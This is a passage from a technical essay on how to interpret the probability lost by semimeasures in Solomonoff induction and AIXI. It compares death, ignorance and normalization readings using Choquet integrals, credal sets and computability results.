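The philosopher Douglas Campbell defended the opposite view three years before the death paper, in a setting with no agent. In *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013), he imagines a black box that has fallen to Earth and stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. A "two-way" prediction method divides all the probability between a 0 and a 1. A "three-way" method also gives some to the possibility that the box will never stamp another symbol. Solomonoff wanted a two-way method, so he had to normalize M. Campbell proposes leaving M unnormalized and using the missing probability as the forecast for the third outcome.

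Each program in the mixture represents a hypothesis about how the source behaves. Solomonoff held that programs which stop "do not result in useful output", but Campbell sees no principled reason to treat them differently from the others. If a program that prints a 0 next represents the hypothesis that the source will print a 0, a program that prints nothing more represents the hypothesis that the source has finished. Campbell adds that the two-way method is safe only for a source that is sure to run forever, and that there are no examples in physics, since the universe is heading for heat death or a collapse.

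Campbell borrows an example from the computer scientist Chris Wallace. A process examines the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight, prints data about each one, and stops after the last, lead-208. A good predictor that has seen enough of the data should be able to foresee that the output will end and where, but a two-way method can't express either forecast.

Campbell also argues that M is more reliable than its normalized version. If a program of length g makes the universal machine imitate the source, then M gives every output at least 2^−g times its true probability, including outputs that end. Campbell infers that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities even if the source can stop. This inference is doubtful, because convergence describes predictions as the number of symbols grows without limit, and a sequence that ends has only finitely many. Sterkenburg likewise finds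 it unclear what it would mean for a predictor to converge on a semimeasure.

A weaker guarantee still holds for M's *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what then happened. Over the whole output, including the end, M's total log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most g bits. This is a strong guarantee for events that recur, because M can't keep making the same large error. But an end occurs only once, and if the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound allows M to have given that end a very small probability.

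### Could the sequence record its own end?

Sterkenburg objects to interpreting the missing probability as something like the end of the universe. Predicting binary sequences is appealing partly because one can translate any other prediction problem into this form. If the world might end, Sterkenburg asks, why not encode that possibility in the sequence?

One could, for instance, write each 0 as 00 and each 1 as 01, and repeat 11 forever once the source has finished. For plain sequences, this is the counterpart of Martin and colleagues' death state. The sequence then never ends, and predicting that the source will finish means predicting the bits 11. But M still loses mass after every string, because the argument for stopping twins applies to these sequences too. Anyone who interprets the lost mass as the probability of death would then have two probabilities for the end, that of 11 and that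 of silence, and would have to explain what the second adds.

Sterkenburg also gives grounds for a reply. The assumption behind M is most naturally read as saying that some monotone machine with random input generates the data. Such a machine can stop, so on this assumption the data can end, and the missing probability is the probability that they do. Sterkenburg adds that this changes the original problem, in which there is always a next bit to predict. The reply shows that the death reading is coherent, but not that missing probability represents an end better than an explicit mark does.

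Silence has the advantage that nothing has to write the mark. If lightning destroys Campbell's black box, the box won't write the mark, 11, on the tape first. But this advantage concerns what the observer will see, and a forecaster can still use the mark as a label for silence.

The other advantage is mathematical. A machine that halts could print an end mark instead, but a machine in a silent loop could not, because no program can recognize in general that a machine will never print again. For the same reason, no program can translate M itself into a mixture with end marks, since the mark would need a probability equal to the lost mass, which no program can approximate from below.

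This is only a limited defence of the death reading. If a program can compute a semimeasure, it can also compute the lost mass and assign it to an end mark, so Sterkenburg's encoding covers every danger with a computable probability, including a constant hazard, ageing and a fatal action. The encoding fails only where the loss comes from programs that never print again and no algorithm can identify this, and these cases least resemble death.

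## Missing probability as ignorance about what comes next

A program stuck in a silent loop is more like a weather model whose last forecast is for Friday than like a dying agent. The weather model assigns no probability to rain or sunshine on Saturday, but it isn't predicting that the world will end. Wyeth and Hutter propose that we can think of every stopped program in this way. The missing probability is then the weight of the models that have no forecast for the next symbol.

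Wyeth's forum essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* explains that the programs in AIXI's mixture compute the world as the agent sees it, which is a stream of percepts. When a program stops, its description of the stream stops, but the mathematics of AIXI doesn't imply that the universe has stopped too. Wyeth regards assuming that it has as a commitment to solipsism, the doctrine that nothing exists beyond one's own experience.

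This is a good objection to saying that the world ends, but a weaker one to Martin and colleagues' definition, which only requires that the agent's percepts end. Wyeth also observes that most theorems about AIXI assume that the true environment is a proper measure, so it never stops sending percepts and only the agent's beliefs lose mass. If the missing probability is the agent's probability of death, as Martin and colleagues define it, then under that assumption the agent gives positive probability to something that cannot happen.

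### Hypotheses and predictors

In the toy mixture, program C prints a single 1 and stops. Sterkenburg distinguishes two views of what the members of a mixture are, and whether C's lack of further output counts as a forecast depends on which view one takes.

On one view, each member of the mixture is a hypothesis about how the data arise. If one of the hypotheses is true, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. This guarantee assumes that some computable process generates the data, an assumption Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate. The statistician Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the computability restrictions that hamper statisticians.

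On the other view, each member is a method of prediction, and the mixture pools their forecasts. No member has to be true, because a bound like the one on M's log loss holds for every member. If a member ν has initial weight w, then ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x), so the mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds ν's by at most −log w bits. Program A has weight 1/2, so the toy mixture's total log loss is never more than one bit above A's, even if the symbols come from a process quite unlike A, B or C.

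C can be read as a hypothesis that the sequence is a single 1, which any second symbol would refute, or as a predictor that has forecast the first symbol correctly and has no forecast for the second. Under either reading, Bayes' rule reduces C's weight to zero when a second symbol arrives. The two readings therefore always give the same weights and updates, and differ only in what C's quarter of the probability represents before the second symbol arrives.

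### The set of compatible measures

People who lack the information to settle on one probability distribution can work with a set of them, a *credal set*. Advocates of *imprecise probability* recommend this especially when the true process may be missing from all the hypotheses under consideration. For a semimeasure ν that gives the empty string probability 1, Wyeth and Hutter use the set

Core(ν) = all probability measures p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

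An event is a set of infinite sequences, such as all those whose second symbol is 1. So far ν has assigned probabilities only to strings, but the definition uses ν(A) for events A. Let P be the distribution over finite and infinite sequences corresponding to ν. Then ν(A) is the probability that P gives to the infinite sequences in A, plus the mass lost at every string whose continuations all lie in A. ν(A) therefore counts only the mass that must end up in A however the stopped sequences might continue.

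In the toy mixture, P gives 1/2 to the endless run of 1s, 1/4 to the string 10 and 1/4 to the string 1. The event that the sequence begins with 11 gets 1/2, from A. The event that it begins with 10 gets 1/4, from B. C's quarter counts towards neither, because the string 1 could continue either way, but it does count towards the event that the first symbol is 1, which gets the full probability of 1. Every measure p in the core must therefore satisfy

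p(11) ≥ 1/2, p(10) ≥ 1/4 and p(11) + p(10) = 1,

so the chance of a 1 after the first symbol lies between 1/2 and 3/4. A measure in the core can divide C's quarter between the two continuations in any proportion. After the string 10, where the only program that fits has stopped, the chance of a 1 can be anything from 0 to 1.

This interpretation works well for slow programs, whereas it would be odd to interpret a slow program as a forecast of death. If B is slow to print its second symbol, the chance of a 1 lies between 1/2 and 1 until the 0 appears, and then the upper limit drops to 3/4. More computing can only narrow the interval. Wyeth suggests treating programs that have not had time to finish like programs that never will, since neither has produced a prediction.

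Updating every measure in the credal set can give a different result from updating the semimeasure and then taking its core. If the second symbol is 1, the mixture drops B and C and predicts another 1 with certainty. But the core contains a measure that puts C's quarter of the probability on sequences beginning with 110. That measure gives 11 a probability of 3/4 and 111 a probability of 1/2, so after 11 it gives another 1 a probability of only 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter's agent in effect updates the semimeasure first, because after a history h it considers only the mass that ν still has at h. This suits the predictor view, since C did not predict the second 1 and its quarter should not count after that symbol appears.

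The core is also limited as a model of ignorance. All its measures are distributions over infinite sequences, so each gives probability 0 to the sequence ending. The interpretation therefore excludes death by assuming that another symbol always comes, and only which symbol comes is uncertain. An agent that was unsure whether the percepts would continue would need a larger set of measures.

The other limitation is that a program that stops makes no predictions about later bits. A forecaster might know that every second bit is 0 but know nothing about the bits in between. A semimeasure can't represent this knowledge. If it leaves the first bit entirely open, it loses all its mass there, and its core then includes sequences that break the pattern. Wyeth suggests that *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them,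 may let models abstain in more kinds of cases.

### The Choquet integral

A credal set gives each action a range of expected payoffs, but an agent that ranks actions needs a single number for each. Wyeth and Hutter get one from an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. It starts from a familiar way to calculate the expectation of a non-negative payoff f under an ordinary probability measure p:

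E(f) = ∫ p(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

A payoff that is at least 4 for certain, and 10 with probability 1/2, has an expectation of 4 + 6 · 1/2 = 7. The formula uses only the probabilities of events of the form "the payoff is at least b", and it still makes sense when the probabilities of separate events don't add up. The *Choquet integral* puts a semimeasure in the place of p:

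∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db.

A second term, not needed here, deals with negative payoffs.

Suppose that a bet on the toy mixture has a payoff f, which is 10 if the second symbol is 1 and 4 if it is 0. The event f ≥ b is certain for b up to 4 and has probability ν(11) = 1/2 for b between 4 and 10, so the Choquet integral is 4 + 6 · 1/2 = 7. Under a measure p in the core, the expected payoff is 4 + 6 · p(11), which ranges from 7 to 8.5, so the integral is the lowest expected payoff. If we swap the payoffs, the integral is 4 + 6 · 1/4 = 5.5. This is again the lowest expected payoff, but the measure that gives it assigns a 1 probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, so no single measure gives both values.

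The Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation over the core. Every measure p in the core gives each event at least as much probability as ν does, so p(f ≥ b) is at least ν(f ≥ b) at every level b, and the expectation under p is at least the integral. A measure reaches this minimum if it puts the mass lost at each string x on a continuation of x with the lowest payoff, which always exists if f is continuous. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved the equality for a broader class of payoffs and set functions. Wyeth pictures an adversary called Murphy who may move the mass lost at a string to any of that string's continuations. The name is borrowed from the decision theorist Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator.

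Wyeth and Hutter's Lemma 12 expresses the integral as an ordinary expectation under P:

∮ f dν = ∫ f_low dP.

Here f_low equals f on infinite sequences, and on a finite string x it is the lowest value of f among the continuations of x. In the first bet this gives 1/2 · 10 for the endless run of 1s and 1/4 · 4 for each of the strings 1 and 10, a total of 7.

### When ignorance and death give the same value

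For an agent, the payoff is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γ_t r_t. The policy π chooses the actions, and π and the environment ν together define a semimeasure ν^π over histories. Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 11 states that if there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them negative and one of them 0, then the Choquet integral of the discounted sum equals the recursive value function (here without the constant factor 1/Γ_1).

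The proof uses Lemma 12. Take a history of n rounds after which the percepts stop. Its worst continuation pays 0 in every later round, so the lowest possible total is

γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_n r_n.

This is what the agent has earned when the percepts stop, and the recursive value function assigns the same amount. The two valuations agree on every finite and infinite history, so their expectations agree too. Wyeth started from the recursive value function and, according to the essay, spent months constructing an integral that would yield it before learning that imprecise probability theory already had one.

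AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1. If 0 is a possible reward, the same AIXI can be described as an agent that assigns death a value of 0 or as one that assumes the worst wherever its models don't predict what comes next. Its choices give no evidence for one description over the other.

The equality fails when the lowest possible reward, r_min, is not 0. The worst continuation then pays r_min in every later round, and with the factor 1/Γ_1 restored,

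Choquet value = recursive value + r_min · D,

which is the earlier formula for a death percept with reward c, with c set to r_min and D again the discounted share of the future that comes after the percepts stop. If rewards run from −1 to 0, a pessimist about missing probability counts each silent round as −1, and in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, where the rewards are 1 and 2, as 1. The death reading counts it as 0 in both cases. Wyeth considers the Choquet integral, and not the recursive formula, the natural way to extend the ignorance reading to negative rewards.

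The death reading is more flexible because it allows any utility for a history that ends, including a high one if the agent had already reached its goal. The Choquet integral always gives such a history the utility of its worst continuation. By Lemma 12, every agent that maximizes a Choquet integral behaves like an agent under the death reading with one particular utility for endings, but the converse does not hold.

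The pessimism can also have an odd effect when the utility function is not a sum of rewards. A history contains actions as well as percepts, so the worst continuation includes the worst actions the agent could take. If the utility function penalizes harmful actions, the agent values the missing mass as though it would go on to take the most harmful ones.

### What a program can approximate

Wyeth and Hutter's second result in favour of the Choquet integral is about computability. Their Theorem 16 covers utility functions that are non-negative, lower semicomputable and continuous, which here means that a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility to any desired accuracy. For these functions, the Choquet value of a policy π is lower semicomputable if ν^π is, and the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if ν is.

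The reason is easiest to see when a program can compute the lowest utility, u_low(x), among the continuations of each string x. As a history grows, Murphy has fewer continuations to choose from, so u_low can only rise. The integral is the starting value plus the expected gains:

∮ u dν = u_low(empty string) + Σ ν(xa) · (u_low(xa) − u_low(x)), summing over all strings x and next symbols a.

Because none of the gains is negative, a program's estimate of the value can only rise when it raises its estimates of ν. In the first bet, the starting value is 4, the only gain is 6 at the string 11, and the total is 4 + 1/2 · 6 = 7.

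The death reading can lose this property when rewards are negative. The recursive value is a sum of terms γ_t r_t · ν^π(h), and if r_t is negative, raising the estimate of ν^π(h) lowers the sum. If all the rewards are zero or negative, a program can approximate the value from above but typically not from below. If some are positive and some negative, the estimate of the value may move in either direction. The Choquet value avoids this problem. Adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to the integral, so if the constant is computable, we can shift a bounded utility function until it is non-negative, apply the theorem and shift back.

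Wyeth and Hutter are cautious about how useful this is. Leike and Hutter's approximations to AIXI need only a limit-computable value function, so the stronger property doesn't improve them. It can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI made computable by limits on computing time and program length, converges, depending on the strength of the proof system. Conditioning on a history often destroys lower semicomputability, as it does for M's predictions. But the agent can avoid conditioning, because a policy that maximizes the Choquet value at the start remains optimal later, except on histories with probability 0.

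With the usual rewards, the two readings give the same value function. The Choquet integral does better only where the value functions differ. That result gives a designer a reason to prefer one value function to another, but it is not evidence about what the missing probability represents.

### Should an agent assume the worst?

Ignorance about the next percept is not by itself a reason to expect the worst one. In the first bet, the credal set allows every expected value from 7 to 8.5. A pessimist uses 7, an optimist uses 8.5, and an agent following the *Hurwicz rule* uses a weighted average of the two. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the ignorance reading does not inherently justify pessimism, and in the essay Wyeth sees "no obvious philosophical reason" for it, even when the uncertainty can't be reduced to probabilities.

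A commenter on the essay offers a practical reason to expect less from the unknown than from the known. AIXI cannot effectively optimize what it is ignorant about. Unless other agents in the environment are helping it or working against it, those parts of the future will turn out about average, which is a lot worse than what AIXI could achieve where it can steer events. This is a good argument, but it supports giving the missing mass an average value, while the Choquet integral uses the minimum.

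Kosoy, who helped develop *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making with credal sets, defends pessimism on different grounds. Kosoy argues that if the true environment belongs to the credal set, an agent that maximizes the lowest expectation is guaranteed to get at least that much on average. Maximizing the highest expectation gives no comparable guarantee.

This guarantee is nearly vacuous for the core of a universal mixture. In the toy case, if the truth is an endless run of 1s, the string 10 has true probability 0. Every measure in the core gives that string at least 1/4, so the truth is not in the core. A universal mixture gives every finite string positive probability, so its core excludes every environment that gives at least one finite string probability 0.

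The guarantee works better for the individual programs. By Lemma 12, the Choquet value of a mixture is the weighted average of the Choquet values of its members, so we can treat each program as a separate credal set with its own prior weight. The endless run of 1s does belong to the core of C, because C predicts only the first 1 and leaves the rest open. An agent in that environment gets at least the value that C guarantees.

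Infra-Bayesianism has the same structure, with a prior over many credal sets. Kosoy points out that such an agent need not guard against every conceivable disaster, because some hypothesis in its prior may cap the probability of that disaster, and the agent can learn to rely on that cap. It assumes the worst only about what it does not know and cannot learn. The universal mixture provides less of this protection, because a program that has stopped drops out of the mixture when another percept arrives, however accurate its predictions were until then.

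Kosoy also argues that pessimism differs little from the Hurwicz rule. A pessimist with a suitably smaller credal set can select any action that the Hurwicz rule selects. If the original prior favoured simple hypotheses, the new one still does, provided that the utility function has a short description and the rule gives the worst case more than a tiny weight. This shows that pessimism is more flexible than it looks. But a pessimist with a smaller credal set is less pessimistic about the original set, so the argument doesn't show that Murphy should control all of the missing mass.

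Wyeth suggests a technical reason why a universal mixture might behave pessimistically anyway. For a history with a short description, a short program can behave as expected until that history occurs and then always print the percept that leaves the worst prospects. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it can print a reward of 0 forever. Because the program is short, the mixture already gives the worst continuation substantial weight. Wyeth claims this without a full proof, and the argument assumes that a program can compute the worst-case utilities and that these utilities do not depend on the agent's actions.

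This weight is part of the probability that the mixture does assign, so it doesn't determine how to treat the missing probability. If the best-case utilities are computable, an equally short program can print the best percepts, and Wyeth concludes that the mixture may act more like the Hurwicz rule than like a pure pessimist. Wyeth thinks the optimistic version may be less natural, for reasons of computability. An optimistic estimate can fall as the computation continues, while a pessimistic one can only rise. In the first bet, for example, the optimist assigns a payoff of 10 to C's quarter of the probability while C has printed nothing. If C were merely slow and later printed a 0, that payoff would drop to 4.

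Wyeth prefers to treat the missing probability as ignorance without being pessimistic about it. If C does not predict the second symbol, its quarter of the probability is unallocated, and an agent can reassign it to the programs that do.

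## Giving the missing probability to the remaining outcomes

The usual way to reassign C's quarter is a rule that Solomonoff introduced and defended. At each step it divides the probability of every next symbol by the sum of those probabilities:

ν_norm(a | x) = ν(xa) / Σ ν(xb), summing over all next symbols b.

After a string x, ν's probabilities for the next symbol sum to 1 − L_ν(x). *Solomonoff normalization* divides each of them by this sum, so they add up to 1 and their ratios stay the same. After the string 1 in the toy mixture, a 1 is twice as probable as a 0 both before normalization (1/2 and 1/4) and after it (2/3 and 1/3). The normalized probability of a whole string is the product of the normalized conditional probabilities along it, and the empty string gets probability 1.

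Normalizing the Solomonoff prior M produces a measure, M_norm, that gives every string at least as much probability as M does. M_norm therefore belongs to M's credal set and, like M, gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any lower semicomputable semimeasure gives it. The convergence proofs need only this second property, so Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, conclude that M_norm predicts just as well as M.

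In the toy mixture, the rule would require dividing by zero after the string 10, because no remaining program prints anything more. This can't happen with M, which gives every string a positive probability.

### Removing every program that stops

A more drastic remedy is to remove the programs that stop. No algorithm can pick them out, but we can still define what would be left. Leike and Hutter trace this *measure mixture* to a 1983 paper by Peter Gács:

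M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy), summing over all strings y of length n, as n goes to infinity.

A program that prints k symbols and then stops contributes to the sum only while xy has at most k symbols. In the toy mixture with x = 1, the sum is 1 for n = 0, falls to 3/4 for n = 1 because C stops contributing, and is 1/2 for n ≥ 2 because B stops contributing too. The limit is the probability that the output begins with x and never ends.

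M̄ loses no mass after any string, but its value at the empty string is below 1. Dividing M̄ by that value gives a measure, M̄_norm. In the toy mixture only A is left, so after the string 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 1.

This shares out the missing quarter, but the measure mixture also removes the quarter that B contributes to a 0, because B prints nothing after that 0. Every measure in the credal set assigns a probability of at least 1/4 to a 0 at this point, so M̄_norm lies outside the set.

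On the death reading, the two rules condition on different events. Solomonoff's 2/3 is the probability of a 1 given that a second symbol arrives, while the measure mixture gives the probability of a 1 given that the symbols never end. We can also condition on something in between, such as the arrival of a whole block of symbols. If we split the toy output into blocks of three and treat each block as one symbol, Solomonoff's rule gives 111 probability 1, because only A prints three symbols. Solomonoff's rule thus depends on what we count as one symbol, and its probabilities approach those of the measure mixture as the blocks get longer.

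### Normalizing each hypothesis first

Wyeth suggests that normalizing each semimeasure in the mixture separately may be more natural. We scale up the conditional probabilities of every hypothesis that still predicts something, drop the other hypotheses, and rescale the remaining weights. In the toy mixture, A and B each predict their next symbol with certainty, so they need no scaling. C drops out, and the weights of A and B become 2/3 and 1/3, as under Solomonoff's rule.

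The agreement depends on treating B and C as separate hypotheses. The toy machine runs one of them when its first input bit is 1, so we could also treat them as a single random hypothesis with weight 1/2. This hypothesis prints a 1 and then, with equal probability, either prints a 0 or stops. Once normalized, it predicts a 0 with certainty, and the mixture gives each symbol probability 1/2. The same problem arises for M, which can be written as a mixture of programs or as a mixture of semimeasures. Normalizing each hypothesis separately can give different forecasts for the two mixtures, although both equal M.

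Normalization can also change what the predictor learns. Suppose two hypotheses make the same predictions, except that one adds a constant hazard of 0.001 per round. Under Bayes' rule, the hypothesis with the hazard loses weight relative to the other with each round survived. If we normalize both hypotheses and update their weights with the normalized probabilities, they become identical and their relative weights never change.

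A simpler rule splits the missing quarter equally between the two symbols. The table compares the forecasts after the string 1.

| Rule | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 0 | In the credal set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff normalization | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| Per hypothesis, with A, B and C separate | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| Per hypothesis, with B and C as one | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| Equal split | 5/8 | 3/8 | yes |
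| Measure mixture, rescaled | 1 | 0 | no |

### No single right measure

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) acknowledge that there are alternatives to Solomonoff's rule but call it "philosophically and technically the most attractive". Wyeth and Hutter think a predictor could do better by redistributing the lost mass, but see no canonical way to do it.

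Each rule adds an assumption about how the stopped programs would have continued. Solomonoff's rule amounts to assuming that C would have followed the proportions set by A and B. The equal split assumes that C would have been as likely to print a 0 as a 1. The toy machine supports neither assumption, because C has no second symbol.

On the ignorance reading, M determines a credal set but no single right measure, and choosing one measure from the set requires a reason from outside M. The death reading doesn't have this problem, because "given that one more symbol arrives" and "given that the symbols never end" are both well-defined conditions, and conditioning on either gives a definite answer.

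### What normalization costs

No program can approximate a universal predictor from below if that predictor loses no mass, so normalizing M has a cost in computability. Leike and Hutter measured this cost on the *arithmetical hierarchy*, a scale of how hard mathematical questions are for a computer. For a prior P, the question is whether P(x) > q for a given string x and fraction q. The relevant levels are:

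- Δ⁰₁: a program can always answer.
- Σ⁰₁: a program can confirm every "yes". For Π⁰₁, it can confirm every "no".
- Δ⁰₂: a program can give provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. This is limit computability.
- Σ⁰₂, Π⁰₂ and Δ⁰₃: the same as Σ⁰₁, Π⁰₁ and Δ⁰₂, but for a program with a halting oracle.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Prediction given a string |
|---|---|---|
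| M | Σ⁰₁ but not Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ but neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁ |
| M_norm | Δ⁰₂ but neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ but neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁ |
| M̄ | Π⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ but neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ |
| M̄_norm | Δ⁰₃ but neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ but neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ |

Predicting with M_norm is no harder than predicting with M, as Lattimore and colleagues note. M is lower semicomputable and M_norm is only limit computable, but a forecaster needs the predictions in the last column, which have the same level of computability for both.

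The measure mixture M̄ is harder to compute. Even with unlimited time, no ordinary program can produce estimates of M̄ that always converge to the right values. Leike and Hutter prove this with programs whose output is infinite only if some hard-to-check condition holds. For example, let p_n print a label for the number n and then run program number n on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing a 0 each time it halts. Then p_n prints forever exactly when program n halts on every input. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which each label has a mirror-image string, and the two strings have the same probability under M̄ apart from the contribution of p_n. A program that could approximate M̄ in the limit could compare these probabilities and so determine, in the limit, which programs halt on every input, which no program can do. The proof covers only universal machines built in this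 way, so it leaves open whether M̄ is as hard to compute on every universal machine.

Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection. If we are willing to use a limit-computable predictor such as M_norm, why not mix over all limit-computable measures directly?

One reply is that the proposed mixture would not be limit computable, because it would dominate every limit-computable measure. That is, for each such measure, it would give every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the measure gives it. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, proved that no limit-computable semimeasure does this. But the objection still has force. Semimeasures were accepted in the first place because M belongs to the class of semimeasures that it mixes, and M_norm has no such property. M_norm is limit computable, but it is guaranteed to dominate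 only lower semicomputable semimeasures. Hutter's theorem implies that some limit-computable measure gives certain strings more probability than M_norm does, by a factor that has no upper bound.

The forum post *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* describes another alternative, a limit-computable mixture of all computable measures. It treats the output of each Turing machine as a series of ever narrower intervals for the probability of each string, and accepts these intervals in stages while they remain consistent. If the machine stalls or its intervals become inconsistent, a fixed rule fills in the remaining probabilities. Every machine thus yields a computable measure, and a machine that already computed one yields the same measure as before. This method repairs faulty programs, whereas the measure mixture has to identify and delete them. The post has not been peer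 reviewed, and Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that such a mixture could not be limit computable. If the proof is correct, forecasters can have a proper measure that learns every computable pattern, with predictions as computable as M_norm's, without using semimeasures.

### Predicting selected bits

For data from a computable source, M and M_norm have the same guarantees. Lattimore and colleagues found a case in which they differ. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary:

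11 00 00 11 00 11 11 …

A child would soon learn to predict the even bits. But if no computable process, even a random one, generates the odd bits, then none generates the whole sequence, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply. Many practical tasks have this form. In online classification, for instance, a program receives an image of a character, predicts its label, and receives the correct label before the next image. A simple rule may connect images to labels even if no simple rule determines which image comes next. Hutter asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff's method could learn such partial patterns, and experts failed to settle the question for six years.

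M_norm does learn to predict the bits that a computable function can predict. Let f be a computable function that takes the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on an infinite sequence and all of them are correct, then the probability M_norm gives to the bits f predicts converges to 1. This holds for every such sequence, not just with probability one.

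To see why, let x be the string before one of f's predictions, r the right next bit and w the wrong one.

1. Take any program that prints xw. Since f is computable, we can run it alongside the program's output and halt the program at f's first mistake, which is w. This turns every program that prints xw into one that prints xw and halts.
2. Let m(y) be the weight of all programs that print y and then halt. This is 2^−K(y), up to a constant factor. The first step shows that M(xw) is at most a constant times m(xw).
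3. A short piece of code can flip the last bit of a finished string, so m(xw) and m(xr) differ by at most a constant factor.
4. By a theorem that Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved in 2010, m(y)/M(y) goes to zero as y grows along any infinite sequence. So m(xr) becomes negligible compared with M(xr).

These steps show that M(xw)/M(xr) goes to zero. The normalized probability of the wrong bit is smaller than this ratio, so it also goes to zero.

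The proof also works if f is undefined on some strings, as long as it either predicts or abstains at every point of the actual sequence. For example, if a sequence consists of programs, each followed by the first bit it prints, M_norm learns to predict those bits, although no computable function could predict the first output bit of every program. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails if f may run forever instead of abstaining. They also leave open how fast the predictions converge and whether M_norm learns partial patterns that hold only with some probability.

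Under M, too, the probability of the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with that of the right bit, but the probability of the right bit may not approach 1 because too much probability can go missing.

The proof uses a program that avoids continuations to which M assigns high probability. Given a number n, the program approximates M from below until one of the two possible next bits leads to a string with an estimated probability above 2^−n. It then prints the other bit and repeats. Each printed bit rules out a separate branch with probability above 2^−n, so the program prints fewer than 2^n bits, then runs forever without printing more. Call the printed string z. Neither one-bit extension of z has probability above 2^−n. But z itself has probability at least a constant times 2^−K(n), because the program needs only n as input. Since K(n) grows no faster than about 2 log n, this is far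 larger than 2^−n when n is large. The semimeasure loss at z can therefore be made as close to 1 as we like.

Lattimore and colleagues join suitable strings of this kind into a single infinite sequence along which the loss comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. They then write every bit twice. Any program that stops after the n-th bit of the original sequence can be turned into one that stops halfway through the n-th pair and is longer by only a fixed number of bits. The loss therefore exceeds some fixed positive number at infinitely many of these halfway points, so the probability that M gives to the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

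By step 4, programs that halt have a vanishing share of the weight along any infinite sequence. Nearly all the loss at these points must therefore come from programs that run forever without printing anything more, like the one that waits forever after printing z.

The failure affects M's probabilities more than the guesses a forecaster would make from them. M and M_norm always give the higher probability to the same next bit, so a forecaster who only has to name the likelier bit will eventually get every even bit right with either. Leike and Hutter used the failure to give the first proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof.

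### Does this support the ignorance reading?

Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, mentions two interpretations of the missing probability. It may be the probability that the sequence is finite, or an "evidence gap" in the sense of Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows evidence to support a group of possibilities without dividing the support among them. Wyeth thinks the selected-bits result supports the second interpretation. If the missing probability is unallocated, giving it to the programs that still make predictions should help when none of the hypotheses is true, as it does here. Wyeth has not heard another sensible high-level explanation.

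The death reading offers one, however. Solomonoff's rule gives the probability of each symbol on the condition that another symbol arrives. Both theorems concern infinite sequences, where another symbol always arrives. On the death reading, M predicts the next bit of such a sequence correctly except that it gives some probability to no bit arriving. Conditioning on a bit's arrival removes this error.

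Ignorance alone also doesn't explain why Solomonoff's rule works. The equal split also treats the missing probability as unallocated and gives a measure in the credal set, but it fails on the doubled sequence. The loss there exceeds a fixed positive number infinitely often, and the equal split gives half of it to the wrong bit, so the probability of the wrong bit doesn't go to zero. Solomonoff's rule succeeds because it preserves M's ratio between the right bit and the wrong one, which was already correct.

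The negative theorem is better evidence for Wyeth's view than the positive one. On the sequence built from the strings z, M's loss comes close to 1 infinitely often, and each time another bit follows. If the loss is read as the probability that the sequence ends, these are very bad forecasts. But the sequence was constructed to make M fail, so it is little evidence of how often such errors would occur on ordinary data.

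### Death as a percept

The same rule works for an agent. After a history h and an action a, it divides the probability of each percept by the sum over all percepts:

ξ_norm(e | ha) = ξ(e | ha) / (1 − L_ξ(ha)).

Under Martin and colleagues' definition of death, an agent that uses ξ_norm always assigns probability 0 to its own immediate death, because under ξ_norm another percept is certain to come. If programs with 99.9% of the weight print nothing more after some action, the agent predicts the next percept using only the programs with the other 0.1%.

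The agent can still predict death as a kind of percept, because normalization doesn't remove the programs that describe a death state, such as an endless black screen with a reward of 0. The agent can also predict that its camera will keep working after its motors burn out, so that percepts continue but its actions no longer affect them.

A normalized agent can't treat a possible end to its percepts as a danger. In the environment where action 2 cuts off the percepts with probability 1/2, normalization makes action 2 as safe as action 1. If the environment instead produces a death percept that repeats forever, the probabilities already sum to one, so normalization changes nothing and the risk stays at 1/2. The equivalence that Martin and colleagues proved for a death reward of 0 therefore fails for a normalized agent, which may value the two environments very differently.

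AIXI's mixture contains both versions. Suppose they have equal weight and are the only ones left. After action 2, the mixture gives the ordinary percept probability 1/2 and the death percept 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is missing. Solomonoff's rule raises these probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. The agent estimates the risk of death at 1/3 instead of 1/2 because half of the weight is on a program that represents death by outputting no percept.

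## Does the missing probability track danger to the agent?

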